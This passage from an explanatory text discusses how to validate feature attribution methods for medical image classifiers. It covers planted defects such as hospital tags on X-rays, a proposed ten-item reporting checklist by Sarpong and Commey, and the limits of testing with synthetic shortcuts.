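Her matched pairs are datasets, which she can build by simulating diagnoses from signs she chooses. She confirms the planted relationship by counting how often each sign occurs with the diagnosis. She can't confirm it from a model's behaviour, because an accurate model may ignore one of two signs that usually occur together. The count is also her easiest baseline, and explanations are worth the effort only if they reveal something the count doesn't, such as a sign nobody had thought to list. For the final step, she asks radiologists who don't know which signs she used in the simulation.

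Marking a feature the classifier ignores can also be a false alarm when debugging the classifier but correct when studying the data. If tags are more common on arthritis X-rays, the tag is correlated with the diagnosis in these data, so an explanation of the data should mark it even if the classifier ignores it. The researcher would need X-rays from other hospitals to find out that the tag isn't a sign of arthritis.

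### Reporting the result

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attribution. Some items define the question, including which output the method explains, what counts as a feature and what baseline it uses. Others cover the method's settings and mathematical properties, the number of samples and the random seeds. The last three are the result of at least one randomization test, one measure each of accuracy and stability, and any known weaknesses that apply.

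Several of these items would prevent problems that have already caused disputes. Authors have to say whether their maps show signed or absolute scores, because that choice decides whether Integrated Gradients appears to pass the parameter randomization test. A bare "pass" is therefore not enough, yet the checklist's own survey lists Integrated Gradients as passing without this qualification. One of the checklist's two model reports describes a set of decision trees as passing a test with "random weights", with no explanation of which numbers in the trees were random.

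The checklist omits the most important evidence for debugging, because a study could complete all ten items without applying the method to both a sound model and a defective one. The developer should therefore also report how many such pairs of models she trained and discarded, how she confirmed the defect, and her detection and false-alarm rates. The checklist applies only to feature attributions, and Sarpong and Commey present it as a proposal, not an agreed standard.

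### The limits of planted defects

A planted tag may be easier to find than a natural defect. The tag is small, has sharp edges and always appears in the same place, and the developer kept only models that relied on it heavily. A real classifier might respond slightly to differences in exposure between two hospitals' machines. These differences would affect the whole picture but change only a few of the classifier's answers. Chaszczewicz warns that results on data with a known correct explanation don't necessarily carry over to real data.

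The developer can test how quickly the method gets worse as the models rely less on the tag. To weaken that reliance, she could make the tag fainter, move it around, or put it on some healthy X-rays as well. If the maps work only when a model changes its answer on nearly nine healthy X-rays in ten, a clean map is little evidence about weaker reliance. The pair she discarded at 38 per cent would be useful for this test.

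A method that reveals one defect may also miss another. Concept scores, for example, revealed tags and stripes but not blur. Sarpong and Commey make a related point about a test by Bastings and colleagues for text classifiers, in which researchers plant a word as a shortcut, confirm that the model uses it and check whether the explanation ranks it highly. The planted shortcut has to match the kind of fault that the developer is worried about. That is easy if she already suspects a hospital tag, but for a fault nobody has imagined, she can only try several kinds of defect and see whether the method finds most of them.
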